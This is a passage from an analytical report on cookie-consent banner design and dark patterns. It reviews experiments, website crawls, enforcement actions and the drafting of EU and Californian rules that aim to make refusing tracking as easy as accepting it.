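Bielova and colleagues measured how quickly a design can affect later choices. Each participant saw one banner design on the first two sites and the neutral banner on the third. The six groups did not all answer alike on the third site, so the designs' effects lasted after they were off the screen. The table compares each group with the people who saw neutral banners throughout. Of those people, 17% refused or personalised on the first site and 19% on the third.

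| Banner on the first two sites | Difference in refusals on the first site | Difference on the third site |
|---|---|---|
| No refuse button | −13 points | −9 points |
| Refuse button highlighted | +17 points | +11 points |
| Traffic-light colours | +21 points | +8 points |
| Labels that mention tracking | +30 points | +17 points |

About 40% to 70% of each effect remained after the design was removed. The experiment took an average of seven minutes, so, as the authors point out, this is close to an upper limit on how much of the effect lasts. Nobody has shown that seeing two banners changes what someone clicks days later. But real users see new banners constantly, mostly from sites whose operators want the same answer.

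Seeing 76% more banners did not change people's choices in *Data Sharing and Website Competition*, a 2024 draft of the browser-extension study. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin compared people who saw a banner at most every 10 minutes with people who saw one at most every 60. Both groups closed banners more often as the week went on. This doesn't contradict the French result, because the extension mixed designs that favoured acceptance with others that favoured privacy, so participants had no consistent pattern to learn. An extra week of banners may also add little to a habit built up over years.

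Experiments that compare a biased banner with a neutral one underestimate the total effect of biased design, because earlier banners have already given people a habit of accepting. Suppose that 55% of people would accept a neutral banner if they had never seen a biased one, but that years of biased banners have raised this to 83%. A site then hides its refuse button and gets 96%. An experiment would report a steering effect of 96 − 83 = 13 points, but biased designs, past and present, account for 96 − 55 = 41 points. The 55% is invented, and nobody can measure the real figure in a country where everyone has already seen thousands of banners. The 13 points correctly describe what the site gained by changing its design, which is usually the question in a case against a single firm.

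For the same reason, a rule requiring equal buttons everywhere may have little effect at first. Many people would keep clicking "accept", and a firm could cite those clicks as proof that people had wanted tracking all along.

### Choosing the neutral design

The steering effect depends as much on the neutral design used for comparison as on the design in use, and no banner is neutral in every respect, since even the order of its buttons can affect choices. Farronato and colleagues used a baseline that listed "settings" first, then "accept", then "reject". Moving "accept" to the top changed the results by a few points, though a person might call either order fair.

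The wording of the comparison banner makes a bigger difference. The French experiment tested equal buttons with both "Accept all" and "Accept to be tracked", which are both accurate labels. Hiding the refuse button raised acceptance by 13 points compared with the generic labels, and by 43 points (96% against 53%) compared with the labels that mention tracking. The choice of labels therefore changed the measured effect by 30 points, more than the 13 points that hiding the button added over the generic labels.

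The amount of detail in a banner also affects consent. Nouwens and colleagues found that listing the purposes of data collection on the first page reduced consent by about 9 percentage points, and listing the companies involved reduced it by 20. Showing both reduced it by 12, less than listing the companies alone. This is odd if more detail always puts people off, and may reflect the small sample. European law requires sites to provide this information, so the detailed banner is arguably the proper comparison. But a long list of unfamiliar company names, some of them gibberish in this experiment, may frighten people without informing them.

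Bielova and colleagues used CNIL's recommended banner, which has short text and two identical buttons, as their control. This is a sensible choice because the banner treats the two answers alike in everything an inspector can see. But the choice is a convention, and a firm under investigation has a strong incentive to propose a different control. If the firm can pick one that already favours acceptance, the measured effect of its own design will be smaller.

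Researchers can partly make up for the lack of an agreed neutral design by swapping the positions of the buttons at random and averaging the results, so that order favours neither answer. They can also report the effect against several reasonable comparison designs. If a design raises acceptance by 10 to 40 percentage points depending on the comparison, researchers can disagree about which comparison is neutral and still agree that the design raises acceptance.

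Another method, which doesn't require a neutral banner, is to compare a design with its mirror image, where the opposite option is highlighted. In France, 18% of people refused or personalised when the accept button stood out and 34% did when the refuse button stood out, a difference of 16 points. A large difference means that many people's answers depend on the designer's choice of colour. It doesn't show which answer those people would have given without any influence, and there may be no such answer for someone who forms a preference only while looking at the banner.

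Kugler and colleagues' method does not need the comparison for the half of participants who were given a goal, because the share of wrong answers is meaningful by itself. But since the goal has to be supplied, the method can show whether people who want to refuse are able to, not how many people want to refuse.

### What people say they want

Another method is to ask people what they want and compare their answers with their clicks. When Bielova and colleagues surveyed participants after the third site, 31% said they were not comfortable sharing their data online in any way, while 52% were comfortable even without knowing what it was for. The researchers conclude that between 31% and 48% of people should refuse or personalise if banners let them follow their preferences. Only 17% did so with the neutral banner, compared with between 34% and 47% with the three banners that encouraged refusal.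 The researchers take this as a sign that designs encouraging refusal bring choices closer to people's wishes.

The match is weaker than it looks because it compares totals, so the people who refused under the tracking labels may not be the people who said they disliked sharing data. A question about comfort in general also doesn't account for the time people save by clicking "accept". People may tell researchers that they care about privacy because it seems the right answer. Their preferences were also poorly informed, since only 48% knew that companies can sell the data that cookies collect, and 15% thought cookies could listen to their conversations.

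People's satisfaction with their choices gives some further support. After the researchers reminded participants of their first choice, 78% of those who had refused were satisfied with it, but only 48% of those who had accepted were. With the tracking labels, 64% of people were satisfied, compared with 54% with the neutral banner and 44% when the refuse button was missing. However, people who saw the tracking labels were less likely to think that the site had presented the options with their interests in mind.

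Designs that favour privacy can also produce answers people didn't intend. Graßl and colleagues asked participants which option they had chosen. Participants answered incorrectly for 2.6% of their decisions in the experiment with designs that favoured agreement, and for 15.3% in the experiment with designs that favoured refusal. Some had probably clicked where "Agree" usually is, or left the pre-selected option alone without reading it. In both experiments, participants had not read the request about 40% of the time. Replacing one option with "Manage options" made people feel slightly more in control, whichever answer it made harder to give. Obstruction would therefore have scored better than two plain buttons in a survey that asked users whether they felt in control.

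Clicks are no easier to interpret. Farronato and colleagues found that closing the banner was the second most common response in ordinary browsing, after accepting. Of their participants, 52.2% thought that closing it rejected cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. People who closed the banner may therefore have been tracked when they thought they had refused.

The study estimates that, among policies requiring a choice on each site, consumers would be best off with one that displays every option clearly and treats a closed banner as acceptance. This result follows largely from the 61% to 65% acceptance rate under the baseline design, which the model uses as evidence of what people want. If habit produced many of those acceptances, the case for an "accept" default is weaker, and refusal might be the better default. Jin finds the acceptance rate surprisingly high compared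 with surveys about privacy and asks whether people accept because they fear that a site will stop working. In the German field study, 48% of users believed that declining would block or break the website. The sample may also inflate the rate, since people who object strongly to tracking are less likely to install a researcher's extension that records their browsing.

Jin also notes that what participants said about privacy did not correlate strongly with what they did. Even the way the question is asked can reverse what most people choose. Kugler and colleagues found that a large majority of people used a "Do Not Sell" option, which stops a company from selling or sharing their data, as long as they saw it. A substantial minority overcame dark patterns to do so. Accepting cookies and allowing the sale of data are different decisions, but they overlap enough to make it doubtful that either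 result reflects a fixed preference.

Under a choice requirement, these doubts matter more for a firm claiming that its users want something than for a regulator claiming that a design changed their answers. The firm has to establish what users prefer, and neither clicks nor surveys do that well, whereas the regulator only needs a randomised comparison.

### The dispute over nudges

In 2022 a wider dispute raised the possibility that choice architecture has almost no effect. *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, combined more than 200 studies with over two million participants. The studies tested techniques such as defaults and reminders in areas such as food and finance. In the corrected version of the paper, the average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share who say yes to a yes-or-no choice from 50% to 68%. Changes to the structure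 of a choice, such as defaults and the effort each option takes, worked better than changes to the information people received.

Mertens and colleagues had noticed signs of publication bias, which arises when experiments that found an effect are published and the rest are not. Small studies then tend to be published only when chance has exaggerated their results, so the average of published studies is too high. In a reply titled *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with statistical models that estimate which results are missing. Their average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people choosing an option from 50% to about 52%, and the data were compatible with no effect.

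The correction depends on assumptions about how results go missing. Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a great deal, so some nudges may well work despite the near-zero average. Better evidence on the size of the bias comes from Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who obtained the complete records of two American nudge units, including unpublished trials. Their *RCTs to Scale* (2022) reports an average increase of 1.4 percentage points across those trials, compared with 8.7 points in academic journals. Part of the gap may reflect differences in what the nudge units and academics tested, but DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of it to selective publication.

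The early research on consent banners calls for some caution. A sample of forty people from a university mailing list is small, and striking results from such samples are more likely to be published than dull ones. The true effect in ordinary use is probably smaller than 22 points, as the browser-extension study suggests. But the central result doesn't depend on small studies. Bielova and colleagues found that hiding the refuse button had a large effect in a sample of thousands, and they also reported that highlighting the accept button didn't work. Graßl and colleagues registered their plans before collecting data and published a null result.

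Hiding a button also differs from most of the nudges in these averages because it makes one answer slower and harder to find. A reminder letter, for example, leaves the recipient's options unchanged. On the scale that Mertens and colleagues used, the French result is almost 0.9 standard deviations, and the American result in ordinary browsing is about 0.13. Both are larger than the corrected average, but the gap between them shows how much the setting matters.

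To judge what an optimizer can do, the effect of the best design it can find matters more than the average effect. Suppose that possible designs have no effect on average, but that their individual effects vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who picks one design at random should expect no change, while a firm that tries 20 designs and can measure them accurately should expect its best one to raise acceptance by about 9 points. Publication bias exaggerates the average effect because readers see only the successful designs, but firms also select for success before showing a design to their customers.

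## How websites responded once rules were in force

Experiments can show how a design affects people's answers, but not how many websites use it. To measure that, researchers use crawls, in which a program visits thousands of sites and records what each one displays and which cookies it sets. They have found many websites that break the rules on consent, and others that follow the wording of the rules but still get users to consent. Regulators can stop violations by enforcing existing rules, but enforcement won't remove a design that the rules permit. That requires changing the rules or removing the incentive to get around them.

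Early crawls found mostly plain violations. In September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular British websites that used one of five leading consent management platforms. They checked whether visitors had to consent by a deliberate act, whether refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and whether all optional boxes started unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests. About a third counted something like scrolling, or just visiting the page, as consent. Treating a visit as consent directly violates the GDPR, which requires a clear affirmative action. Half of the sites had no button for refusing everything, and 56% had ticked optional boxes in advance.

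Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020), in *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, examined the consent signal that a site's software passes to advertisers. According to Nouwens and colleagues, 12.3% of 1,426 sites signaled consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and 54% of the 560 sites the team reviewed more closely had at least one violation. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, put the share of sites that signaled consent early at 10%.

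Later crawls covered far more sites. Bouhoula and colleagues visited 97,000 sites popular in the EU and found that 56.7% of banners with an accept button had no refuse button. In *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (2025), Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues covered 254,148 sites in 31 countries. They found a refuse option on the first page of 45% of banners and judged 15% minimally compliant. That is slightly above the 11.8% found in 2019, but the newer test was stricter in one respect: it also required the accept and refuse buttons to be about equally prominent.

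The research points to six ways to follow the wording of a choice requirement, or nearly follow it, while defeating its purpose. A website can steer visitors within the permitted layout, move the effort to a later step, ask again after a refusal, charge for refusing, claim that it needs no consent, or record the refusal and track the visitor anyway.

### Steering inside the permitted layout

A website can provide the refuse button that a rule requires but draw attention away from it. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, measured how often this happens. They visited 2,579 sites in December 2024, once from France and once from New York, and collected 894 apparently compliant banners with buttons for accepting, refusing and changing settings. A computer vision model scored how strongly each button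 draws the eye. The accept button clearly stood out from the other two on 38% of the banners, and the refuse button on 7.6%. Accidental differences in layout should favour refusal about as often as acceptance, so most of the imbalance probably comes from deliberate design or testing.

A simpler method, checking only for a highlighted accept button, would have caught 27% of the banners. Button size and position also affected the scores, as did showing an option as a text link instead of a button, so a rule about colour alone would miss those designs.

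Banners on EU sites favoured the accept button more often than banners elsewhere (42% against 29%). Grossman and colleagues take this as a response to regulation, since sites that can no longer hide the refuse button have more reason to use subtler methods. That is plausible, but the comparison was made at one point in time, and European sites may have different design habits or use different consent platforms. Showing that the rule caused the difference would require following the same sites from before it took effect.

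Websites have more freedom in how they word the refuse option. In their 2025 crawl, Nouwens and colleagues found that 27% of refuse options had a label such as "Accept necessary", so a visitor who wants to refuse sees two buttons that begin with "accept".

In the experiments, highlighting the accept button had a much smaller effect than hiding the refuse button. A site that replaces a hidden refuse button with a dull one therefore probably loses most of its power to steer users, so a rule that forces this change probably achieves much of its purpose.

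### Moving the effort to a later step

California's Consumer Privacy Act lets companies sell and share personal information until the person objects, so the choice it protects is opting out. Later amendments made it the first American law to ban dark patterns explicitly. The regulations require opting out to be easy to understand, take few steps and be no harder than opting in.

In *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (2024), Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues tested what companies did under these rules. Of 1,000 popular websites, 542 had an opt-out link, and 330 of those belonged to businesses large enough for the law to apply. In March 2024 one researcher tried to opt out of all 330 using the details of an invented Californian, while software recorded every click and took screenshots. A second researcher independently labelled the dark patterns from the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.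 The team followed up on emails from the companies for two months.

Of the 330 requests, 85 (26%) failed or ended without a clear answer, which the paper rounds up to "nearly 30%". The researchers couldn't submit 37 of them. The page on the CVS pharmacy site returned an error, the delivery service Postmates required a login, and the clothing shop Anthropologie told people to complete the request by email or phone. The other 48 were submitted but had no clear outcome. For example, the College Board, which runs school tests, asked for the name of the person's high school and the name and date of a test they had taken.

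The researchers judged that 41 of the 85 failures broke an explicit requirement of the regulations, such as the rules that the process must work and that a business must comply within 15 working days. They were unsure about another 9. In the remaining 35, the company had not said clearly whether the request had succeeded. Southwest Airlines, for example, replied "Thank you for your submission". This broke no explicit rule, because the law allows businesses to confirm an opt-out but does not require it. Some of these companies may well have stopped selling the data, but the customer can't tell and so has little basis for a complaint. A few of the other failures may be due to the invented profile, since a real customer could have supplied the missing details.

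The team also looked for twelve dark patterns on the 292 sites where it had managed to submit a request, and found at least one on 200 of them.

| Status under California's rules | Dark patterns, with the number of sites |
|---|---|
| Clearly prohibited | Having to confirm one's identity (71), having to verify oneself to read the company's messages (41), more steps to opt out than to opt in (24), cookie settings in place of a real opt-out (21), separate requests for selling and sharing or for each service (17) |
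| Uncertain | Nine or more clicks (56), long disclosures to read through (41), controls that are hard to see (27), confusing choices (19), further tasks after the request (6) |
| Not explicitly covered | No clear confirmation (62), a puzzle to prove that the user is human (8) |

The paper's discussion mentions six prohibited patterns, but its detailed comparison with the regulations marks only these five. Counting each pattern once for every site that used it gives 393 cases, of which 174 were clearly prohibited, 149 were uncertain and 70 fell outside the explicit rules. The clearly prohibited cases, the largest group, need enforcement. Clearer wording is needed for the uncertain cases. For example, California requires "minimal steps" without giving a number, so a company with a ten-click process can argue that every click is necessary. Tran and colleagues had to set their own limit of nine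 clicks, one standard deviation above the average.

The two patterns that the rules don't explicitly address are the clearest loopholes, though they may still be illegal. The regulations also ban elements that confuse consumers, and the researchers think this presumably covers a vague receipt. They still say the lack of a confirmation requirement leaves designers "wiggle room".

Much of the extra effort came after the customer had submitted the request, so an inspector who checked only the opt-out page would miss it. Some companies sent a verification link that soon expired, and anyone who missed it had to start again. The researcher had to solve a puzzle and verify an email address to read a message from the National Football League. Locked message portals like this appeared on 33% of the sites that used the privacy platform OneTrust and were uncommon elsewhere, which suggests that companies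 got them with the software.

The rules seem to have helped. Companies resolved 74% of the researchers' requests, compared with 40% in an earlier test by Consumer Reports, and far fewer asked for burdensome proof such as a government ID. But the earlier test concentrated on data brokers, whose business is selling personal information, so the two figures are not a direct before-and-after comparison.

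### Asking again after a refusal

Even if a website respects every refusal and its banner has identical "accept" and "refuse" buttons, it can get more people to accept by asking again on later visits. Suppose people who want to refuse have a 10% chance of clicking "accept" each time they see the banner, through haste or fatigue, and the site asks on every visit until they accept. After ten visits, about 65% of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will have accepted.

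It is unknown how often websites repeatedly ask visitors for consent, because crawls are bad at detecting it. A crawler normally arrives with an empty browser, so each visit looks like its first. Bouhoula and colleagues left repeated asking out of their results because they rarely saw it and couldn't always reproduce it. Soe, Santos and Slavkovik (2022), in *Automated detection of dark patterns in cookie banners*, point out that it is a sequence of events, which a single image can hardly capture. Repeated asking can also be innocent, since a site will ask again if the visitor has cleared the browser's data.

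The best evidence that repetition works is Willis's account of the American banks, where many customers agreed to overdraft coverage partly to stop the repeated offers.

### Charging for refusal

*Paying for Privacy* (2024) describes the "pay-or-tracking wall", a notice that lets visitors pay, accept tracking or leave. *Thou Shalt Not Reject* (2023) gives the example of the German news site Spiegel, where a subscription button replaces the usual button for refusing cookies or changing settings.

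Estimates of how common these walls are differ widely. Morel and Fredholm (2023), in *Legitimate Interest is the New Consent*, found 431 on the world's top million websites. In their 2025 crawl, Nouwens and colleagues found a pay button on 0.24% of banners overall and 2.28% in Germany, but they couldn't check how well their software recognised such buttons because their test sample contained almost none. Grossman and colleagues found walls on 6.3% of the EU sites they visited in December 2024 and on none outside the EU. They compare the EU figure with the 0.7% reported in the first study of the subject, published in 2022. But half of the sites on their EU list were very popular ones, so the choice of sites may explain some of the apparent growth.

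According to Grossman and colleagues, most of the European authorities that have taken a position permit these walls if the price is fair, although the European Data Protection Board has advised against them as a general solution. A wall is therefore usually an adaptation to the rules, unlike a hidden refuse button. Publishers have a reasonable case for using walls, since they earn less from visitors who refuse tracking, have no duty to give their articles away, and state the bargain openly.

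Clicking "accept" at a consent-or-pay wall shows only that the visitor prefers tracking to paying or leaving. Someone who would pay €1 a month to avoid tracking will accept it rather than pay €4, even if they would have refused for free. The site also sets the fee, so if it earns more from tracking than from subscriptions, it can test prices as it tests button colours and keep one that hardly anyone pays. A rule about the layout of the two buttons doesn't prevent this, so regulators have to decide what price is fair.

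### Claiming that no consent is needed

The law requires companies to offer users a choice only for certain activities, so a company can try to classify its activity as exempt. The GDPR lets companies use personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the interests of the person concerned. Nouwens and colleagues (2025) say that websites began to justify tracking this way as regulators and courts ruled out implied consent and pre-ticked boxes. Morel and Fredholm found that websites with pay-or-tracking walls relied extensively on legitimate interest and consistently mixed it up with consent.

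Whether claiming legitimate interest is a loophole or a violation depends on which law applies. A task force of European regulators has said that websites cannot use legitimate interest to avoid the consent that a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires for cookies. The claim explains only a small part of the tracking that follows a refusal. Bouhoula and colleagues found it on 16.2% of the sites where such tracking occurred.

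Websites can also get around consent requirements by describing their cookies vaguely. Bouhoula and colleagues found cookie banners on 48,843 sites. Of these sites, 26.1% used advertising or analytics cookies but mentioned neither purpose in the banner's opening text. The figure was still 20.5% after the crawler had opened the banners' further pages. These include sites that say they use cookies "to improve user experience", which could describe almost anything.

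Tran and colleagues asked the publisher Scholastic to honor their right to opt out under California law. Scholastic declined on the grounds that it didn't sell what people commonly understand to be personal information. It added that it might share some data, and sent them to its cookie settings. The right to opt out covers sharing as well as selling.

### Recording a refusal and tracking anyway

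When Bouhoula and colleagues clicked the refuse button on 16,231 sites, 65.4% of the sites still used advertising or analytics cookies. These sites were breaking the rules unless they had another legal ground, and the design of their banners made no difference to whether they used these cookies after a refusal. The most popular sites were more likely to have a refuse button, but also more likely to ignore it. Among sites with the button, 70% of those in the top 1,000 of their country kept tracking, compared with 56% of those ranked around 100,000. Bouhoula and colleagues call this a façade of compliance. Popular sites may also carry more advertising, so they would have more trackers to switch off and more chances to miss one.

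Refusing is still useful despite these figures. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted the requests that web pages sent to tracking companies. Sites with a banner sent an average of 43 before the visitor answered, 219 after an acceptance and 45 after a refusal, so refusing prevented about four-fifths of the tracking that accepting would have brought. Tracking rose above its level before the answer on 62% of the 602 sites where the crawler managed to refuse, but the average shows that the rise was usually small. The larger failure is tracking before the visitor answers. Bouhoula and colleagues found advertising or analytics cookies at that stage on 73% of sites with a banner.

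Consent given on one site can also undermine a refusal on another. As *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) explains, a visitor who accepts tracking on one site may receive a cookie from an advertising company. If a second site loads material from the same company, the browser automatically sends that cookie before the visitor responds to the second site's banner.

Withdrawing consent works less well than refusing it at the outset. *Measuring Compliance of Consent Revocation on the Web* (2024) reports that withdrawal did not reduce the number of advertising and analytics cookies on 69 of 120 sites. On 22 of 136 sites, the stored record still showed consent after the visitor withdrew it, so any advertiser reading that record would still see the visitor as consenting.

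These findings don't prove that anyone decided to ignore the visitor. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) explains that when a visitor refuses tracking, a site normally still contacts the advertising companies, attaches a note that the visitor has opted out, and relies on each company to discard the data. An owner who installed a banner but never connected it properly to the trackers gets the same result as one who disregards refusals on purpose, and a crawl can't distinguish the two. Bouhoula and colleagues suspect both ignorance and malice. The difference matters for enforcement because a warning letter may be enough for a careless owner, but one who ignores refusals deliberately will compare the likely fine with the revenue.

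### What enforcement changed

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) is the longest record of how banners have changed. It is based on old versions of 11,364 sites in 30 European countries, replayed from web archives. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both acceptance and refusal rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. The archives missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact levels.

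Some of the improvement closely followed enforcement. After CNIL fined Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, at the end of 2021, Google changed its banner across the EU. Dimova and colleagues counted 16% more French sites with a refuse option by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. CNIL's earlier recommendation and the end of its grace period in March 2021 had produced no similar jump. One of the authors works at CNIL, but an independent study of 389 German sites, cited by Grossman and colleagues, also found an improvement. The share of banners with both accept and refuse buttons on the first page rose from 15% to 48% between 2021 and 2022.

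Complaints also led websites to change their banners. In May 2021 the privacy campaign group noyb took action against 500 websites that used OneTrust's banners, and by August 42% of them had fixed the problems. This is better evidence of what caused the changes than the general trend is, because noyb named the sites and many of them changed within three months.

However, timing alone can mislead about causes. The largest jump in Dimova and colleagues' data came between December 2023 and September 2024, and they could not trace it to any single cause. They also found that countries with more cookie cases had more compliant banners (a correlation of 0.42), as did countries whose regulators had published guidance (0.62). But the regulators' actions may not explain these correlations, since a country where people care about privacy may have both an active regulator and careful website owners.

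In their 2025 crawl, by contrast, Nouwens and colleagues found little evidence that guidance or fines had affected compliance, and reported that consent management platforms accounted for 18% of the variation in it. They compared sites at one moment and required equally prominent buttons for compliance, while Dimova and colleagues followed sites over six years and looked for any refuse option. Comparing countries also misses a fine's effect on banners in other countries. Slovakia had no recorded cookie cases and no published guidance, yet 43% of its banners offered refusal in 2024, slightly more than in France. The evidence over time is more convincing on whether guidance and fines had an effect, at least for refuse buttons.

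The rules also seem to have made pre-ticked boxes less common, though the real fall is probably smaller than the measured one. Two crawls from 2019, the year the EU's highest court ruled such boxes invalid, found them on about half of sites. Grossman and colleagues found them on fewer than 2% of banners in 2024. However, the British crawl from 2019 included the settings pages behind the banner, while the 2024 study looked only at the first page. Some pre-ticked boxes may therefore survive on settings pages, which few visitors open.

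The presence of a refuse button is also a weak measure of success, because a site that fears a fine for a missing button can add one without changing its tracking. Dimova and colleagues recorded whether sites offered a way to refuse, but not whether they honored refusals.

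## Wording the requirement so that it is harder to evade

Anyone drafting a choice requirement can test a proposed wording against the known evasions before it becomes law. European and Californian lawmakers have used several kinds of wording, and each stops only some evasions.

### An open standard

The loosest wording requires only that the choice be free and leaves regulators and courts to decide what that means. The EU's definition of consent has included the words "freely given" since 1995. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, add that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment".

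The standard that users must choose freely covers almost every evasion. A regulator can argue that a barely visible refuse button, a ten-step opt-out, constant repeat requests or a high fee for refusing makes a choice less than free. The standard doesn't cover a company's claim that it needs no consent, because it applies only where the law requires consent.

A company can dispute each of those arguments, and sometimes it wins. In January 2023 a task force of European regulators reported on banners that had an accept button but no refuse button beside it. The vast majority of the authorities thought such banners broke the law, but a few disagreed because the ePrivacy Directive doesn't mention a refuse option. CNIL's guidelines had declared all cookie walls unlawful because consent must be free. In June 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that CNIL could not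 derive a general ban from that requirement in non-binding guidelines.

EU consumer law has had a broad standard since 2005, when the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive banned unfair practices in general. In 2022, a study published by the European Commission found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers, as the consumer organisation BEUC (2026) notes in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Not all dark patterns are illegal, so the figure doesn't measure lawbreaking, but the general ban clearly hadn't deterred many designers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work* that existing law often already prohibits these designs, but that they have kept spreading because regulators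 have to establish unfairness through a complex legal assessment.

### Banning named designs

In 2013 the German company Planet49 ran an online prize draw with two checkboxes on its entry form. Entrants had to tick the first, which allowed the company's sponsors and partners to send them marketing. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which allowed cookies that tracked entrants across the web to target advertising at them. A German consumer federation sued, and in October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent. The court reasoned that nobody can tell whether a person who leaves the box ticked has agreed, has not read the text or has never noticed the box.

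An inspector can see at a glance whether a firm is complying with a ban like the one on pre-ticked boxes, and such a ban can achieve a lot. A firm that loses its most effective design falls back on the next most effective, so the ban reduces acceptance by the difference between the two. For pre-ticked boxes that difference was probably very large, since no other design tested on consent banners has raised acceptance nearly as much.

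But the Court of Justice did not rule on the first box, because the German court had not asked whether Planet49 could require people to accept marketing in order to enter. A company could comply with the judgment by unticking its boxes and still require consent for entry.

A newer example is the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026. Under the draft, a free trial turns into a paid subscription only if the customer actively confirms this when the trial ends. The law professor Christoph Busch, one of four experts quoted in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), welcomes the rule but points out that it covers only free trials, so a trial that costs just one euro would escape it.

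### Why precise rules invite evasion

Legal scholars distinguish rules, which specify in advance what is allowed, from standards, which leave a judge or regulator to decide afterwards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it suits conduct that happens often. Consent banners fit that description. Software can check 250,000 websites for a missing refuse button but can't determine whether each site's visitors chose freely.

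This argument leaves out how people respond to a rule, as tax law shows. It matters little if a rule gives the wrong answer in an unusual case, as long as the case stays unusual. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), David Weisbach argues that taxpayers make such cases common. Once a rule taxes some odd transaction lightly, they rearrange their affairs so that they can carry it out. Lawmakers then add another rule, which complicates the code without closing the gap for long. Weisbach proposes backing up the precise rules with a broad standard against abuse.

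An optimizer treats design rules the same way. Few companies now have a reason to charge one euro for a trial instead of offering it free, but the proposed European rule would give companies a reason to do so.

Broad standards also create problems, including for honest firms. The owner of a small online shop can't tell whether a regulator would consider a particular shade of grey in a design manipulative, and a firm that faces a large fine can fairly expect to know beforehand what the law forbids. Uncertainty may also help the most aggressive companies, which can pay lawyers to argue that their design is different.

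### Requiring equal effort

An equal-effort rule requires one choice to be as easy to make as the other. Article 7(3) of the GDPR, for example, requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Such a rule is almost as easy to check as a ban on a named design, but the regulator doesn't have to anticipate every layout. The standard also adjusts to each site's design, so a site that lets people accept with one click must let them withdraw with one click, and it can make withdrawal harder only by making acceptance harder too.

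Article 7(3) covers withdrawing consent, though, not refusing it. Google relied on that gap in its defence, and CNIL's committee closed it by interpreting what free consent means. Besides fining Google, the committee gave it three months to make refusing as simple as accepting for French users, or pay €100,000 for each day of delay.

In a parallel decision, CNIL fined Facebook €60 million. Facebook's users could refuse cookies only on a second screen, by clicking a button labelled "Accept Cookies". CNIL also considered this label confusing, a judgment it could not have made by counting clicks.

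California wrote the comparison into its rules. Regulations in force since March 2023 require "symmetry in choice", which means that the path to the more private option must not be longer, more difficult or more time-consuming than the path to the less private one. They come with examples:

- "Accept all" next to "Preferences" is not symmetrical, but "Accept all" next to "Decline all" is.
- "Yes" next to "Ask me later" fails, because people can only postpone the decision.
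- A "yes" button that is larger or in a more eye-catching colour fails.
- For an opt-out, the count of steps starts at the click on the opt-out link and ends when the person has completed the request.

The last example matters because so much of the effort that Tran and colleagues recorded came late in the process.

In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly for breaking the symmetry rule. Honda's website used a cookie tool from the privacy platform OneTrust. Visitors needed two steps to turn off advertising cookies, moving a switch and then confirming, but only one to turn them back on. The fine also covered other violations, such as demanding more personal details than an opt-out needs, so its size doesn't show how heavily the agency penalized the extra click. The case still shows that an inspector needs little evidence under this wording.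 Under an open standard, Honda could have argued at length about whether one more click affects users' freedom to choose.

An equal-effort rule forces a site to replace a hidden refuse button with two equal buttons, a change that lowered acceptance by 13 points in the French experiment. The rule doesn't require labels that mention tracking, which lowered acceptance by another 30 points, and a site operator who wants consent has no reason to add them.

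Repeated requests also get around the rule, because each one can make refusing as easy as accepting. A fee for refusing gets around it too, unless the drafter counts money as effort. The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with price separately. It requires the largest platforms, the only ones it covers, to offer people who refuse to have their data combined an equivalent service that uses less of it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under this provision because for most of 2024 Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could only pay or consent. The Commission did not have to decide what price would have been fair.

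Lawmakers can fix gaps in precise rules as they appear, but this takes much longer than the few hours a busy website needs to test a new design. Since January 2026, California's regulations have required businesses to give people a way to check that an opt-out has gone through, which closes a loophole that Tran and colleagues had found almost two years earlier.

### Where guidance and evidence part

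Regulators usually issue guidance on how designers should apply the law. In *Two Worlds Apart!* (2024), an essay in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Nataliia Bielova, Cristiana Santos and Colin Gray compared seventeen guidelines from EU regulators with eleven user studies of consent banners. They found many gaps between the designs regulators recommend and those researchers had tested. Regulators also contradicted one another, and regulators and researchers had little influence on each other's work. The French experiment, which Bielova and other researchers ran with CNIL, is a rare exception.

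Guidance and evidence agree most closely on the refuse button. Most regulators want one on the first page of the banner, and most experiments found that hiding it raises acceptance.

Regulators agree less about colour. California treats it as a matter of symmetry in its example of the brighter "yes" button, and in late 2024 CNIL ordered several publishers to change banners that played down the refuse option through its colour, size or position. But the European task force declined to set a general standard for colour and contrast, and chose to judge each banner separately. In the experiments, highlighting the accept button had only a small effect. A rule on colour is still worthwhile because it places no burden on honest sites, but a regulator with a limited budget shouldn't start there.

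Guidance lags furthest behind the evidence on wording. Wording had the largest effect of the elements tested in the French experiment, yet regulators mostly ask for clear language without specifying the labels, and CNIL's own recommended banner uses generic ones. This restraint is reasonable, because a state that dictates the words "Accept to be tracked" is arguably steering people itself. But it lets the party seeking consent choose the wording.

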